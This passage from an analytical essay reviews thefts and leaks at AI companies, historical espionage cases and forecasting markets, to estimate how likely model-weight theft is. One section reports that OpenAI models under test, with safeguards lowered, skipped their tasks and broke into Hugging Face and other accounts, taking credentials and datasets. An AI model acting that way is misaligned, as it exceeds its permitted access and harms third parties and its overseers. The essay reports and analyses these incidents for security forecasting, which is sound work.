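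Whether a government ordered a theft matters more to a forecaster than to the victim. A government that rewards people for bringing home foreign technology can get much of what it wants without giving any orders, and a strict count of state thefts will leave out such cases.

### The OpenAI forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

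OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the break-in in April 2023 but decided against a public announcement, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. They may well have been right about the hacker, but a company that doesn't report an intrusion has to rely on its own investigators, and intelligence agencies have better information than companies do for working out who is behind one.

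Some employees were more worried. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him over a separate disclosure, which he called a pretext. The company disputed his description of its security. A hacker who reads staff discussions learns who works on what, which is useful for planning a theft, even if the hacker has not stolen a model.

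### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited its release because it was so good at finding security flaws. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They got in through the systems of an outside contractor, with help from a member who worked for one. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

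The group could query the model but did not control the servers that held the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Unauthorized users can, however, collect a model's answers for distillation. The case also shows that limiting a model to a short list of partners does not always keep outsiders from using it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also exposed material by mistake, in incidents that involved no break-in and were not thefts. In March 2026, a packaging error led Anthropic to publish more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that users had already made about a thousand copies and that, as far as its author understood, the files did not include the weights. OpenAI briefly showed some customers unreleased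 models in a menu, without exposing any weights, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their usual safeguards lowered. Instead of doing the assigned tasks, the models broke into Hugging Face to look for secret information that would help them in the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data.

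The models also got into accounts on other services. OpenAI reported that it had seen no evidence of wider harm to those providers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that one of the accounts belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and that OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

Neither company reported that the models had taken weights, and forecasters have since been asked whether they did. Most weights on Hugging Face are free to download, so only the private weights that customers keep there would be worth stealing. No person wanted the data and no government ordered the break-in, so the case could not count as state theft whatever the models took. It is relevant because the intruders were AI models, not spies or criminals, and RAND's classes of attackers describe teams of people.

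### Stolen code at Mistral and Suno

In May 2026, hackers stole internal source code from Mistral, whose model had leaked in 2024. They had tampered with a software toolkit, and they threatened to publish the code, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected.

The same campaign reached OpenAI. PixelMind AI, a news aggregator, reported that the attackers had compromised two employees' Macs, after which OpenAI replaced the digital certificates that prove its programs are genuine. A criminal group called TeamPCP had inserted malicious code into more than 500 widely used software packages and had reached an estimated 3,800 internal code repositories. The group does not seem to have targeted AI companies in particular. OpenAI and Mistral were among many organizations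 whose programmers had installed the infected packages.

Suno, which makes AI-generated music, suffered a similar attack in November 2025. A hacker used a self-spreading program to get an employee's credentials and then took source code and customer records. According to Cyber Daily's *Suno data breach affecting 55m users* (2026), the breach exposed the personal data of 55.3 million people. Suno said the hacker had obtained "no sensitive personal information", according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. The code attracted attention because it reportedly showed how Suno had collected songs to train on. None of the reports mentions model weights.

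As of early December 2026, no other company or government appears to have said publicly that someone stole a model's weights by breaking in.

### How near the attackers came to weights

Attackers read OpenAI's internal discussions and took over two of its employees' computers, and an insider at Google took files about its supercomputers. Nobody is publicly known to have reached either company's frontier model weights through these incidents.

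This could be a sign that the weights are well guarded. The people who got in were mostly individuals and criminal groups, at most OC3 in RAND's terms, and a company at SL3 should be able to hold them off.

But most of the attackers weren't after weights. TeamPCP wanted credentials and ransom, the LLMjacking group wanted access to resell, and Ding wanted to build a computing company. A criminal who steals a frontier model has trouble selling it, since few buyers could run it and all of them would attract attention. The fact that these people left without weights is therefore weak evidence of how a state trying to steal them would fare. The cases do show that attackers far weaker than a state can get into a staff account or an employee's laptop, which are early steps in such an operation.

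In October, Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, but in November it reported access to weights. The October notice was probably honest, since investigators need weeks to reconstruct what an intruder did. But a company's statement that it has found no sign of theft is much weaker evidence in the first days after a breach than after a full investigation, and Mistral's and Hugging Face's reassurances also date from those first days.

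### How long the public waited

The time from a breach to its disclosure ranged from about a day at NovelAI to about 22 months in the Google case, counting from when Ding began copying. Cases became public quickly when an attacker published the files or a company had to warn its customers, and slowly when the attacker had taken only the company's own secrets. American breach laws mostly protect personal data, which is why Uber had to notify state officials about its drivers' licenses. OpenAI had no customers to warn about the forum and did not disclose the breach publicly. A theft of weights would be more like the OpenAI case than the Uber one, since weights are company property and contain no customer records in the ordinary sense.

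Even a prompt disclosure can leave out basic details. A week after Hugging Face announced its break-in, neither it nor OpenAI had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to answer journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

How each case came to light matters as much as the delay. NovelAI's thief published the files. Suno's hacker gave data to the news site 404 Media months after the breach, and Mistral's attackers threatened to publish what they had. People who knew about the OpenAI and Mythos cases talked to reporters. An intelligence service would not publish stolen files, threaten to publish them or give them to reporters, though someone at the victim company might still talk. Otherwise, the theft would become public only if the victim disclosed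 it, as Fireworks and Hugging Face did, or if it led to a prosecution, as with Ding. Both depend on the victim noticing the theft.

These delays also make a year without reported thefts weaker evidence that none happened. If a state had stolen weights in October 2025 and the news had taken as long as it did for the OpenAI forum breach, the public would learn of it around January 2027. The measured delays come only from cases that eventually became public, so they understate how long a typical theft stays hidden.

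The table lists the cases in the order they began. "None known" in the state column means that no one has publicly reported state involvement, which does not rule it out.

| Case | Who got in | What they took or reached | Weights? | State involved? | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from May 2022 | Linwei Ding, an employee | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and supercomputers | No | Ding meant to benefit Chinese state bodies; no public proof that officials directed it | About 22 months from the first copying, about two from Google's discovery of it |
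| NovelAI, October 2022 | Unknown outsider | Source code and an image model | Yes, complete | None known | About a day |
| OpenAI forum, early 2023 | A hacker whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual | Staff discussions of AI designs | No | None known | About 15 months after OpenAI told its staff |
| Suno, November 2025 | A hacker | Source code and customer records | None reported | None known | About eight months |
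| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A small group, one of whom worked for a contractor | Use of the model | No | None known | Two weeks |
| Mistral, May 2026 | A criminal group | Source code | None reported | None known | Days |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models, during a test | Internal datasets and credentials | None reported | No | Days after detection; start date not given |
| Fireworks, found October 6, 2026 | A financially motivated criminal group | Access keys, billing records, datasets and weights | Yes, incomplete | None known | Three days for the breach, 34 for the weights |
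| Fireworks, October 24, 2026 | Not named | Files on development machines, some with customer data | Unclear | None known | 16 days |

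## State theft of other closely guarded technology

Most of the people who broke into AI companies between 2022 and 2026 were criminals or lone hackers, and few of them wanted weights. State theft of military secrets has a longer record, and the thieves succeeded more often. The owners of those secrets, unlike Meta in 2023, also knew that foreign spies wanted them.

### The F-35 files

In July 2014, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman. Su later admitted conspiring with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014 to break into the networks of American defense contractors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. His two co-conspirators were Chinese military officers. A judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison.

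Su told the two officers which companies and people to target. One officer broke into a network and emailed Su lists of its files. Su marked the ones worth taking, and the officer copied them. Su then translated some of the files, and all three helped write reports on what they had stolen for the intelligence department of China's General Staff. The list for the C-17, a military transport plane built by Boeing, ran to 1,467 pages and covered 50,000 files, according to Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014). Su cut it to 146 files and folders.

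On May 3, 2012, Su emailed one of the officers a Chinese translation of a document that included the flight test plan for the F-35, America's newest fighter. The plan laid out how many aircraft the makers would build for testing, how they would test each component, and which techniques they would use to find the plane's limits. Prosecutors wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) that skilled staff had spent nearly 60,000 hours on the plan.

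Retellings tend to overstate what was stolen. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, said that China stole many of the F-35's plans and designs and built a copycat fighter with them. The court papers support only the theft of the F-35 test plan and photographs of training slides about the missile launcher on an older fighter, the F-22, though other operations may have taken more. The size of the C-17 theft is also uncertain. The hackers claimed 85,000 files, while Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, put the number at about 630,000.

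China's gains from the theft are harder to establish than what it took. Su wrote that the F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels", but Su hoped to sell the data and had reason to exaggerate its value. AINonline (2016), an aviation news site, reported that Su's data had been credited with helping a Chinese manufacturer develop the Y-20, a cargo plane that resembles the C-17. The resemblance is weak evidence of how much the data helped.

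Many companies worked on the F-35, and Jeffrey described the hackers as starting with the less secure ones and using them to reach others, so they did not have to beat the best defenses in the program. Because the contractors shared files, investigators couldn't always tell which company a document had been stolen from, even when they had the thieves' own emails.

### The Manhattan Project

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the United States with the British team that joined the American atomic bomb project. The British vouched for him, and the Americans made no inquiries of their own. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the uranium needed for a bomb. From August 1944 to June 1946 he was at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons.

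Fuchs loaded secret papers, including a scale drawing of the plutonium bomb, into his car, drove out of the compound and handed them to a Soviet agent in the nearest town, according to London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. When he had no copy of a document, he wrote down the equations from memory. The agent, Harry Gold, also collected sketches from David Greenglass, an Army machinist at the same laboratory.

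On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a device similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in an interview that Fuchs alone had advanced it by one to two years (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). These were guesses by American officials who could not see inside the Soviet project, but the committee gave a sensible reason for them. The Americans had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before gaseous diffusion proved far superior, and anyone who knew what Fuchs knew could skip the other two. The Soviets gained the kind of know-how that RAND's follow-up study distinguishes from model weights, and they still had to build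 the factories.

Manhattan Project security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Their agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. The project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that they had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, 2014), but Klaus Fuchs was already spying for the Soviet Union by then.

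Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviets atomic bomb secrets, came under suspicion when American authorities passed Britain a lead about three years after he had returned there. The British arrested him in early 1950. Nobody had caught him by noticing that something was missing. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who gave the Soviets uranium samples in Canada, fell under suspicion because a Soviet cipher clerk defected with papers in 1945.

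The congressional committee counted three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely passed them on, plus a physicist who had fled east. Its list left out two of the four spies now known to have worked at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the Army technician Oscar Seborer. Hall admitted spying only after the US government released decoded Soviet messages that identified him, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. Historians confirmed Seborer as a spy in 2019, according to *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021). The committee published only unclassified material, so some officials may have known more than it printed, but a count based on the public record in 1951 would have missed half of the Los Alamos spies.

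### SolarWinds

The Manhattan Project's spies carried out paper documents, while the attackers behind SolarWinds, the Russian operation that Nevo described in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, worked through a chain of suppliers. They began with companies that resell Microsoft products and often keep access to their customers' systems. On the networks they reached through these companies, they used a flaw in Microsoft's login system to collect every user's name and password. Investigators think, but are not sure, that the attackers used the same method to get into SolarWinds, which makes software for managing company networks.

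The attackers tampered with the system SolarWinds used to assemble finished programs from source code. The company's programmers saw clean code, while customers received a version with a back door. The attackers tested the method on SolarWinds' servers for months before attacking any customer. Once installed on a chosen target, their program stayed inactive for about two weeks, then contacted its operators with messages that looked like ordinary SolarWinds traffic. The operators controlled each of the roughly 200 break-ins manually.

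The security firm FireEye eventually noticed suspicious activity. Once investigators knew what to search for, they found similar activity in many places, which suggests the signs had been there earlier. Nevo also said that China was using a different flaw in SolarWinds' software at the same time to get into several government agencies.

Nevo warned against assuming the worst about what Russia took, because attackers who can send themselves some Pentagon documents cannot necessarily get all of them. The SolarWinds hack is strong evidence that a state can get inside a well-defended organization and stay there, but weaker evidence that it can reach what the organization guards most closely. That would include an AI company's weights, if the company has protected them better than its email.

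| Case | How the thief got access | How long the access lasted | From first access until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su Bin and two officers | Hacking contractors | Up to 5 years and 5 months | Up to 5 years and 9 months |
| Fuchs at Los Alamos | A job in the laboratory | 22 months | About 5½ years |
| Seborer at Los Alamos | A job in the laboratory | Part of the war | About 75 years |
| SolarWinds | A supplier's software update | About 14 months | About 14 months |

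### How long intruders go unnoticed

Famous cases are a poor guide to how long thefts typically go unnoticed, because long-running thefts are more likely to become famous. Security firms have broader data. Mandiant measures "dwell time", the number of days between a break-in and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage.

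Spies who used a back door called BRICKSTORM stayed in their victims' networks for an average of 393 days, according to Google Cloud. They put it on devices such as routers and VPN equipment, which usually can't run security software. In many of these cases the intruders had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs, so Mandiant could not work out how they had entered. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days. An AI company in that position might find the intruder and still be unable to tell whether its weights had been stolen months earlier.

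Like the delays at AI companies, both figures leave out cases that nobody has found. They also count time only up to detection, which can come long before disclosure. So a lack of public reports by early December is very weak evidence that no weights were stolen in the second half of 2026.

The absence of reported thefts from 2023 or 2024 is more informative, though only up to a point. If half of the espionage cases that Mandiant investigates come to light within four months, and even the BRICKSTORM intruders were found after about 13 months on average, most thefts from those years that will ever be noticed should have been noticed by now. Any others would have to be unusually well concealed, or the victims and governments that know about them would have to be keeping quiet. Both have happened before. The Los Alamos spies went undetected for years, and OpenAI kept quiet about its forum breach.

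### The missing denominator

The F-35, the atomic bomb and SolarWinds are all cases in which theft succeeded, so they cannot establish the risk of theft on their own. Estimating that risk also requires a denominator, and two are relevant here.

The success rate of state theft can't be calculated from known thefts without the number of attempts. If states are known to have stolen ten military secrets, they may have tried 12 times or 1,000 times, which would put their success rate at 83% or 1%. The true rate is also higher than known cases suggest if some thefts were never discovered, and lower if some failed attempts were never reported. Neither the number of undiscovered thefts nor the number of unreported failures is public.

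A base rate for state theft also requires a count of the secrets worth stealing. That count includes every weapon design that a rival state wanted and never got, but histories rarely cover designs that were never stolen. The cases above therefore cannot give a yearly chance that a state will steal a given secret.

The closest thing to a study that counts attempts as well as successes is a US Defense Department database of Americans caught spying, which includes people arrested before they had passed anything on. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150 cases. About one in four of the spies (39) failed to deliver anything, and a fifth of all the cases lasted five years or more. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the database to 209 people. Among the 67 who began after 1990,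 three-quarters passed information.

About three in four of the Americans in Herbig and Wiskoff's study succeeded in passing information, including all but one of those recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The study's percentages imply about 33 such recruits, so around 3% of them failed. Among the other 117 or so, about a third failed. Most of this group had volunteered, so they had to find a buyer and risked approaching the FBI by mistake.

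Gregory Justice, an engineer at a satellite contractor, is an example from after the period Herbig studied. According to the complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Gregory Allen Justice* (2016), he gave technical files to a man he believed was a Russian agent, for $500 or $1,000 per meeting. The man worked for the FBI. Russia had not attempted anything, so the case should not be counted as a failed state operation. If the database contains many arrests like this one, the overall failure rate overstates how often states fail.

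Other gaps in the data bias the success rate upward. If a foreign service approaches an employee who refuses, the attempt has failed, but the database omits it because the employee never became a spy. The database also omits hackers who can't get through a firewall. The 3% is therefore the failure rate among people who had already agreed to help, and finding such people may be the harder step for a state. "Succeeded" also means only that the person passed something, which could be far less valuable than the plans of a weapon.

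Changes in law enforcement affect the numbers too. Three-quarters of the interceptions happened in the 1980s, after the government had become more willing to prosecute spies in open court and Congress had passed laws that made such prosecutions easier. Herbig and Wiskoff acknowledged that they could not know how many spies the government had identified in secret or never identified.

There is no comparable database for hacking. Jeffrey argued that most state attacks are never detected, citing leaked target lists from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. Most of the names on those lists do not appear in public reports of breaches. The lists are valuable evidence because they come from the attacker, but a listed name may mean only that the agency wanted to get in. The comparison shows that the public misses most state targeting, but it does not show how much of that targeting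 succeeded.

### How far the comparison with weights holds

In the military cases, the states with the most reason to want a frontier model stole technology from organizations that spent heavily on security and expected to be attacked. They usually did so through a weak point at the edge, such as a subcontractor, a reseller or a colleague whom an ally had vouched for. AI companies have such weak points too, as the stolen Fireworks key that led into Cursor showed. A government that made stealing a leading model its top priority and kept trying for several years would probably succeed unless the companies greatly improved their security.

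Past thefts of other technology are much weaker evidence about whether a state will make the effort to steal model weights in a particular year. Jeffrey thinks advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that doing so is expensive and they have to choose. Using an unknown software flaw in an attack can expose the flaw, and replacing it can cost millions of dollars. Jeffrey still expected in early 2024 that states had already stolen weights and other secrets from AI companies, but offered no specific case.

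The strongest objection to comparing AI model weights with other stolen technology is that models become outdated quickly. The bomb design that Fuchs passed on in 1945 was still useful in 1949, and the F-35's test plan described an aircraft that would fly for decades. The best AI model may be second-rate within a year. An operation that needs five years cannot target a model that will lead for six months, so the famous thefts, which took years, might seem irrelevant.

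Not all of that time was needed for a single theft, though. Su's group operated for more than five years because it kept stealing new things, and Fuchs delivered documents at several meetings. The slow part of SolarWinds was getting in and staying hidden, which the attackers did not have to repeat for each file. A state with 14 months of access to an AI company could copy whichever model was best at the end, or every model as the company finished it. The timing of a theft would then depend largely on how early the state began to prepare. A theft in February 2027, the month AI 2027 gives, would require the state to already have a foothold in December 2026 or to gain one within weeks.

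## Crowd-forecasting questions on stolen weights

Past espionage shows that states can steal well-guarded secrets, but not how likely a state is to steal a model's weights by a given date. Users of the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold have estimated the probability of events of this kind. The four main questions, all still open, are about weights leaving a leading AI company. Only one names a foreign country, and its probability of 50% came from three traders. The most active question had 36 traders and a probability of 41%, but a theft by criminals would count as well as a theft by a state.

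### How the two sites arrive at a number

On Metaculus, each user enters a probability and can change it at any time. The site publishes the median forecast, giving recent forecasts more weight. Users earn scores for accuracy but stake no money. How extreme the outlying forecasts are doesn't affect a median, which is why Metaculus's figure for an OPT-175B leak was lower than the average forecast.

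When a question has few forecasters, one new forecast can move the median sharply. Suppose six people enter 5%, 10%, 30%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The median is 45%, halfway between 30% and 60%. If a seventh person enters 20%, the median drops to 30%, even though none of the first six changed their forecast.

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana (Ṁ). Anyone can write a question, and its author usually decides how it resolves. Each Yes share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens, and each No share pays Ṁ1 if it doesn't. When a Yes share costs Ṁ0.41, the site displays a 41% chance. Traders mostly buy from a pool of shares that the site manages by formula, so a single bet moves the price even if nobody else is trading.

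In the simplest version of such a formula, the pool holds *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares and keeps the product *y* × *n* constant. The price *p* of Yes satisfies *p*/(1 − *p*) = *n*/*y*. When someone bets on No, the site turns the mana into equal numbers of Yes and No shares, adds them to the pool, and gives the trader No shares until the product returns to its old value. The pool now has more Yes shares and fewer No shares, so the price of Yes falls.

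A new market has a starting price before anyone has traded, and that price is not a crowd forecast. Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced…*, a market on whether a training run would cost more than $1 billion, displayed 55% with no traders.

### The four open questions

The broadest question is Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*. It resolves Yes if someone steals or leaks such weights before January 1, 2030. It covers any system that a leading company has developed, so a leak of an old or minor model would be enough, and one like LLaMA's would easily qualify.

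Six people had made forecasts on the question by December 2024. At that time, the page displayed 65% beside "Your forecast of Crowd Median" and 57% beside "Your forecast". These appear to be form fields for visitors to fill in, so the 65% can't be taken as the view of Metaculus forecasters.

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* covers a narrower event, a theft that the victim admits. The market resolves Yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The attack must occur after the market opened. The market probability was 41% on May 9, 2026.

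Many thefts would not count under these rules. An employee copying the file onto a drive would probably not count, since no cyberattack took place. Neither would a theft from xAI or Mistral, or one that American officials announced but the company refused to confirm. But if a teenager hacked in and stole a small, outdated model, the market would resolve as Yes, provided the company had kept that model private and admitted the theft.

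The May price is also out of date, since none of the four companies appears to have made such a disclosure by early December. If 41% was right on May 9 and the risk was spread evenly over the 236 days left in the year, the chance remaining on December 5, with 26 days to go, would be 1 − 0.59^(26/236), or about 6%.

Russia is the only country named in any of the open questions. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…* argues that Russia cannot make its own AI chips and depends on smuggling and Chinese exports, so it struggles to train models near the frontier. With a stolen model, Russia could skip the training and use its few chips to run as many copies as possible. This is a better motive than the commercial one Banerjee doubted, because it doesn't require Russia to sell anything.

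The rules of the Russia market are detailed, and they set a high bar:

- The victim must have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the stolen model must have taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.
- The thief must get the complete weights, or a snapshot from at least 70% of the way through training. A failed attempt does not count.
- An authoritative source must name Russian actors specifically. An American, British or EU government can do this alone. A security firm's report needs backing from a major news outlet, and a newspaper investigation needs several independent sources, technical details and statements on the record.
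- The theft and the attribution must both come before January 1, 2030.

The rule on snapshots would help with a case like Fireworks, where "incomplete" could mean several things. The rule on training could cause trouble because it would exclude a leading model trained with less computation, however capable it was.

The market could resolve Yes without any involvement by the Russian government, because sophisticated hacking groups based in Russia, including well-organized criminal gangs, count along with the intelligence services. The price was 50% in December 2025. The market had only three traders, so that is probably either the opening price or the result of bets that cancelled out.

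The fourth open question, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, was prompted by OpenAI's own models breaking into Hugging Face. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the models had used at least three previously unknown security flaws, some of them in OpenAI's systems, so it was reasonable to wonder whether they had also taken OpenAI's weights. The question is whether anyone will confirm that they did. On September 9, 2026, the forecast was 7%, from 14 forecasters. A Yes would be evidence about how well OpenAI contains its models, not about espionage.

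### How the events nest

A state theft that someone has publicly attributed is one kind of publicly known theft, and a publicly known theft is one kind of theft or leak. For the same companies and the same period, the probability can only fall as the event narrows:

P(attributed state theft) ≤ P(publicly known theft) ≤ P(theft or leak)

The wider figures therefore set only an upper limit on the chance of an attributed state theft. That chance also depends on what share of thefts states carry out and how often anyone identifies them.

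The questions on the two sites fit this scheme only loosely. If Russian intelligence bribed an engineer at xAI and the American government said so, the Russia market could resolve Yes while the four-company market resolved No. The deadlines also differ, so a price of 50% for Russia before 2030 doesn't contradict a price of 41% for any thief before 2027.

Anyone who believed the Russia market's 50% would have to put the chance for 2030 of a theft or leak by any actor at 50% or more, and well above that after adding China, other criminals and careless employees. Only three people traded on the Russia market, so few traders can have worked this through.

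| Question | Who could be the thief | Who must make it known | Participants | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, stolen or leaked before 2030 | Anyone, including a careless insider | No particular source in the wording | 6 in December 2024 | No reliable crowd figure |
| Manifold, one of four companies before 2027 | Any hacker | The company | 36 in May 2026 | 41% |
| Manifold, Russian actor before 2030 | Russian state or sophisticated Russian group | A government, the victim, a security firm or a major newspaper | 3 in December 2025 | 50%, probably the opening price |
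| Metaculus, Hugging Face break-in, confirmed before 2027 | OpenAI's own models | No particular source in the wording | 14 in September 2026 | 7% |

### What a disclosure requirement does to a figure

The four-company market is about an announcement of a theft, so the chance of a theft must be at least as high as the chance of the market resolving Yes. The gap depends on how many thefts companies disclose in time.

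A price of 41% implies an implausibly high chance of theft. If there is at most one theft, and the victim has an even chance of finding and announcing it before the deadline, a 41% chance of an announcement means an 82% chance of a theft. If only one theft in five were announced in time, even a certain theft would give just a 20% chance of an announcement, so traders would have to expect several thefts to justify 41%. Traders who took the rules seriously and agreed with RAND's experts that most sophisticated state attacks stay hidden would hardly have paid that much, unless they thought thefts were very frequent or expected the thief to be a criminal who would publish the files.

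More likely, some traders bet on their impression of how well AI companies guard their models and paid little attention to the disclosure rule. An automated trader made this criticism on the market's page when it explained its bet against Yes at a price of about 54%. It argued that the market would resolve Yes only if attackers stole weights, not just code or data, and the company announced the loss, which it has every incentive to play down. It put the chance of a Yes at about 25%. By then the market had been open for about two and a half years without resolving Yes.

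Banerjee described why a state might keep a theft quiet, so a market that pays out on announcements is worst at measuring the state thefts that the scenarios describe.

The question on weights "stolen or leaked" has this problem too. Its title doesn't require an announcement, but someone still has to learn of the event before the question can resolve Yes. If a foreign intelligence service hid a theft until 2030, all four questions would resolve No.

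### Thin trading and automated traders

The four-company market is small even by Manifold's standards, with about Ṁ1,800 traded by May 2026. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, which covers many events in one market, had 248 traders and Ṁ62,000 of trading in June.

The smaller market moves easily. An automated trader's Ṁ78 bet on No lowered its price from 43.3% to 39.6%, which under the simple formula above means the pool held about 980 Yes shares before the bet. Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000. Betting it all on No would push the price from 41% to about 15%, and betting it all on Yes would push it to about 80%, until someone else bet against the move.

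A thin market can still be accurate, because others can profit by correcting a bad price. But the reward is play money, which the market ties up for months, and the correction requires a trader who cares about a fairly obscure question. The Russia market's pool appears to hold only about Ṁ107. The same Ṁ78 bet would cut that market's price from 50% to about 25%, but nobody had placed it.

The automated trader that staked the Ṁ78 put the chance of a Yes at 18%. It placed an order to buy No shares until the price fell to that level, but its stake ran out when the price was still near 40%. A Manifold price is therefore not an average of what traders believe, since a trader with a strong opinion and a small stake barely affects it.

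The comments on the page, one estimating 25% and the other 18%, may come from a single program, though they look like the work of two. The later comment gives the trader's total position as Ṁ140, which is the sum of the earlier bet of Ṁ62 and the later bet of Ṁ78. If one program made both bets, the two low estimates are one trader's opinion at two dates.

A market price can still be useful when some of the traders are bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a startup founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money market, and the post's author believes it. But bots vary in quality. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the five best bots in a fall 2025 tournament beat the bare models they were built on by 5 to 11 points per question, and bots that drew on more sources of research tended to score higher. A bot on Manifold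 could be far better or much worse than the average human trader, and the price doesn't show which.

The comment explaining the 18% estimate wrongly says that Anthropic "explicitly stated weights were not stolen" when outsiders used Mythos Preview. Anthropic reportedly said only that it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond a contractor's environment. Correcting this would raise the estimate slightly at most, since the question's rules require the company to say that it believes someone stole the weights.

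The bot had also used AI 2027 as a source, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to test the scenario against the market. One of its reasons for betting against a theft in 2026 was that the scenario's security forecast places China's theft in early 2027. If other traders did the same, the market's price would partly reflect the scenario, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation.

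Small markets sometimes contain information that the public lacks. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerned a market on whether a public letter about AI risk would appear. One commenter objected to calling this a prediction, because people who already knew about the letter had created the market and driven its price. An employee who knew of a concealed theft could trade on it in the same way, so a sudden, unexplained rise in the four-company market would deserve attention, even with 36 traders. In the recorded trades, the price instead fell from about 54% to about 41%, and the public comments explain the decline well enough.

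The bot's 18% to 25% is easier to defend for May than the market's 41%, because it takes into account that a theft must be disclosed to count and that two and a half years have passed without a qualifying announcement. The bot's estimate still comes from a single program. An estimate for state theft would have to be even lower, because the market also counts theft by criminals.

### China, real money and expert panels

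In AI 2027, China steals the weights, but no open question on either site appears to be about theft by China. The nearest match is a closed Manifold market, "China has/already had access to GPT-4 weights; proof before 2025", listed in *Markets by Saint Germain*, a page of one user's questions. Its displayed price was 5%, with 15 traders. Another of the user's markets, on whether GPT-4's weights had already leaked on the deep or dark web, showed 9% with 35 traders.

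These low figures are more useful than the Russia market's 50% because some people did trade on them, but they still can't serve as an estimate of Chinese theft. The 5% combines the chance that China had the weights with the chance that proof would surface before 2025, and the wording doesn't specify what counts as proof, so even a trader who was sure that China had GPT-4 could sensibly have bet No.

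Other questions cover only leaks. Manifold's *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked?* had two traders in October 2025. It counts a leak only once anyone can download the files online, and its author specified that a researcher's demonstration of a leak would not count. A theft by a state that kept the weights to itself would not count either.

Real-money markets have more at stake and attract more traders. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million and that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Yet neither Polymarket nor Kalshi, the two largest such sites, appears to have a market on weight theft. Such a market would be harder to settle than one on a model release, which is easy to check on a known date, because a theft may never become public. The people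 best placed to bet on a theft would also be the victim's security staff or the thieves.

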